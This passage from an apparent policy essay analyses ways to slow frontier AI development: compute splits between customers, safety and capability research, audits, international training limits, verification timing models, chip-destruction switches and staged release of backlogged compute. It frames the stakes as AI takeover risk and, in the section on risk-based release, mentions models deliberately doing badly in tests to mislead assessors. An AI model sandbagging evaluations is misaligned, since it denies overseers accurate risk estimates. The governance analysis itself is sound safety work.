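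A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check this split. They would also have to make sure that serving customers didn't become a way to train models, since a company could pay an outside firm to generate data with its AI and send back the best results. The group therefore wants companies to stop buying AI-generated data and to stop training on customers' conversations.

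Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to advance capabilities would then be paying the full cost of research that its competitors could use. But if companies have to publish too much, they may keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group suggests starting with a minimum of 5% and raising it to 25% if the arrangement works.

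Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every rule milder than switching off the chips depends on knowing what the chips are being used for. Even a ban on using new models for research fails if a company can run them on chips that nobody monitors. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job with the chip-hours it used, and that independent auditors verify the totals. They don't think basic logs would withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

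They also estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they expect to be too short to prevent an AI takeover. Growth in compute limits the delay, as it does for Gan's lab that starts a year late. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If its total compute doubles every six months, 15% of the total will match today's 64% in just over a year. For the same reason, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens an 18-month takeoff to only 22.1 months in another of Li Gan's models (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

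A regulator would have to halve the cap every six months to keep research compute from growing, so a cap of 15% would fall below 4% within a year. If Larsen and Dean's 6% error means 6% of all compute, the error would then be larger than the share the company may use for capabilities. A percentage cap can therefore hold research compute down for only about a year unless audits improve or the total number of chips stops growing.

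This design leaves few chips idle, but companies can still move them back to capability research when the rule ends. The think tank IFP proposes redirecting compute only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would then have a reason to shift resources to new applications, safer models or society's defences. No backlog of unused compute would build up before that point, but the threshold would have to trigger in time.

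More safety research doesn't have to slow capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a lab moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, and keeps capability research on schedule. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. For the same loss to customers, the best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. No unused compute builds up that could cause a later jump in capabilities, but people outside the lab get no extra time to prepare.

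### Limits on training and tracking of chips

A country will keep a domestic rule only as long as it can tolerate its rivals catching up, so a slowdown of many years probably needs an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also known as Plan S, is a complete draft of one. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations anyone may use to train an AI, but people could still use today's safe applications. The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would let a smaller training run produce a more dangerous model.

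Inspectors would have to find existing chips, bring them together in monitored facilities and check what they run. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> operations, Colossus 2 could exceed it in 28 minutes at the efficiency assumed earlier, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch large sites continuously and also find quite small ones. The draft would introduce its controls in stages, and it describes several ways to locate chips that owners have already bought.

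If the agreement failed after ten years, any chips added by then would already be in large data centres and connected to power.

### Why verification has to improve during a pause

Growing compute can also weaken an agreement while it is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from the leader's advances. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

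If both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower overtakes it. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
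|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% a month |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% a month |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% a month |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% a month |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating is fast enough when the pause begins, but a year later, a follower that cheated would move ahead before being detected.

The last column is calculated from what each country stands to gain. On Gan's invented scale, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If the leader detects cheating in time, it restarts development and both countries are back in the race. If the chance of detection is p, a cheater can expect 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than cooperating when p is at least 32%. If the cheater needs less time to catch up, the monthly detection rate must be higher to reach 32%.

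But monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed prices, 1.5 buys a detection rate of at most 5.6% a month. The required rate passes this limit after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

That date moves a great deal with the inputs:

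| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never begins |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable, without speeding up a cheater. The example also stops applying at month 31.8, because from that point the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. A rival with as much compute as the leader would be harder to deter. It could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so at the original price of monitoring the agreement could never begin.

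Gan chose the values and prices for illustration, so the dates don't forecast how long a real treaty would last. A 32% chance of catching a cheater in time only removes the incentive to cheat, and a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. The example also treats being overtaken for a while as a decisive loss, although in the model the leader still reaches the end of takeoff first after its scheduled pause. If the countries face the high risks in Gan's takeoff model instead of the milder ones in the example, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

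Countries have a strong reason to want more time than this. In the model, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a shared one-year pause lowers it to 27%, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. But the 7% figure holds only if the first country to complete takeoff can end the danger from the other country's AI. Otherwise, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

### Capping production, or making new chips destructible

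In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the stock of chips would stop the monitoring requirement from rising. One proposal for a long slowdown relies mainly on heavily limiting the supply of compute and lets research on algorithms continue. Its proponent guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The most advanced chips come from very few factories, so new production should be easier for inspectors to count than chips already spread around the world. But inspectors would also have to look for secret factories, and a country outside the agreement could build its own industry. A production cap also wouldn't remove existing chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, those chips would do the work of 243 times as many after five years, so a cap alone would still let unused capability build up through better algorithms.

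The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which chip production continues under joint control. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers make their work public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the hardware controls begin with the two countries jointly controlling the supply of new chips and sharing knowledge of where all existing chips are. The plan is meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

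In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. They also say that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That seems more likely while the open projects are advancing than during a five-year pause, when they would stay at the same level and be easier to catch.

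The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address its own warning about "dry tinder", the chips that would accumulate during a slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, the chips built under it would be disabled or destroyed. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. Both countries would be left with roughly the hardware they had when they signed, so neither could use the accumulated chips for a sudden leap.

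This works only if the count of chips is very accurate. Suppose a country hides 5% of its chips and the other side destroys 90% of the rest. The country keeps 14.5% instead of 10%. If the other side destroys 99% of the rest, the country keeps about 6% instead of 1%. The switches would also have to work in a crisis, against an owner who has had years to disable them. By 2040, hospitals, banks and factories might depend on the same data centres, which would make both governments reluctant to break the agreement, but also reluctant to use the switches if the other side broke it. Destroying chips would not erase knowledge of the methods discovered in the meantime, though if research were public, both countries would at least have that knowledge.

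There is a serious possibility that a slowdown agreement would collapse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Their analysis also finds that an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of this happening during a five-year pause would be about 28%. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. Still, odds like these are a reason to decide before signing what happens to the chips if the agreement fails.

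### Releasing the backlog in stages

If a pause ends as planned, the agreement can control how quickly chips return to research. Suppose regulators let research compute double twice as often as the total stock of compute does. Using up the backlog would then take as long as the pause did, so a two-year pause would need a two-year release. Inspectors would have to work for at least four years, and a new government might not keep to the schedule.

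The release of unused compute could also depend on danger instead of dates. In the AI Futures Project's most ambitious option for American companies, independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum. In the group's example, the maximum averages about a 1% chance of irreversible AI takeover per month. A company could use more of its chips when it had good evidence of safety, and would have to stop when it didn't. But assessing danger takes far more judgement than counting chips. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, models might deliberately do badly in tests, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

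A risk limit slows research most near the end of takeoff, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. That could backfire if a rival is still racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly risk limit on the leading country alone raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous. Instead giving 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety from the start lowers the chance to 41%. A risk limit is therefore better suited to an agreement that binds both countries than to a slowdown by one.

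Another safeguard is a deployment lag, which allows only older models to help with AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months ago. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research compute, but would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag keeps working later. A lag would be especially useful when a pause ends, since it limits how soon each generation of AI can help build the next, however many chips a company has. It would not stop a company from using all its backlogged compute for one training run, so the size of runs would still need a limit when that compute is released.
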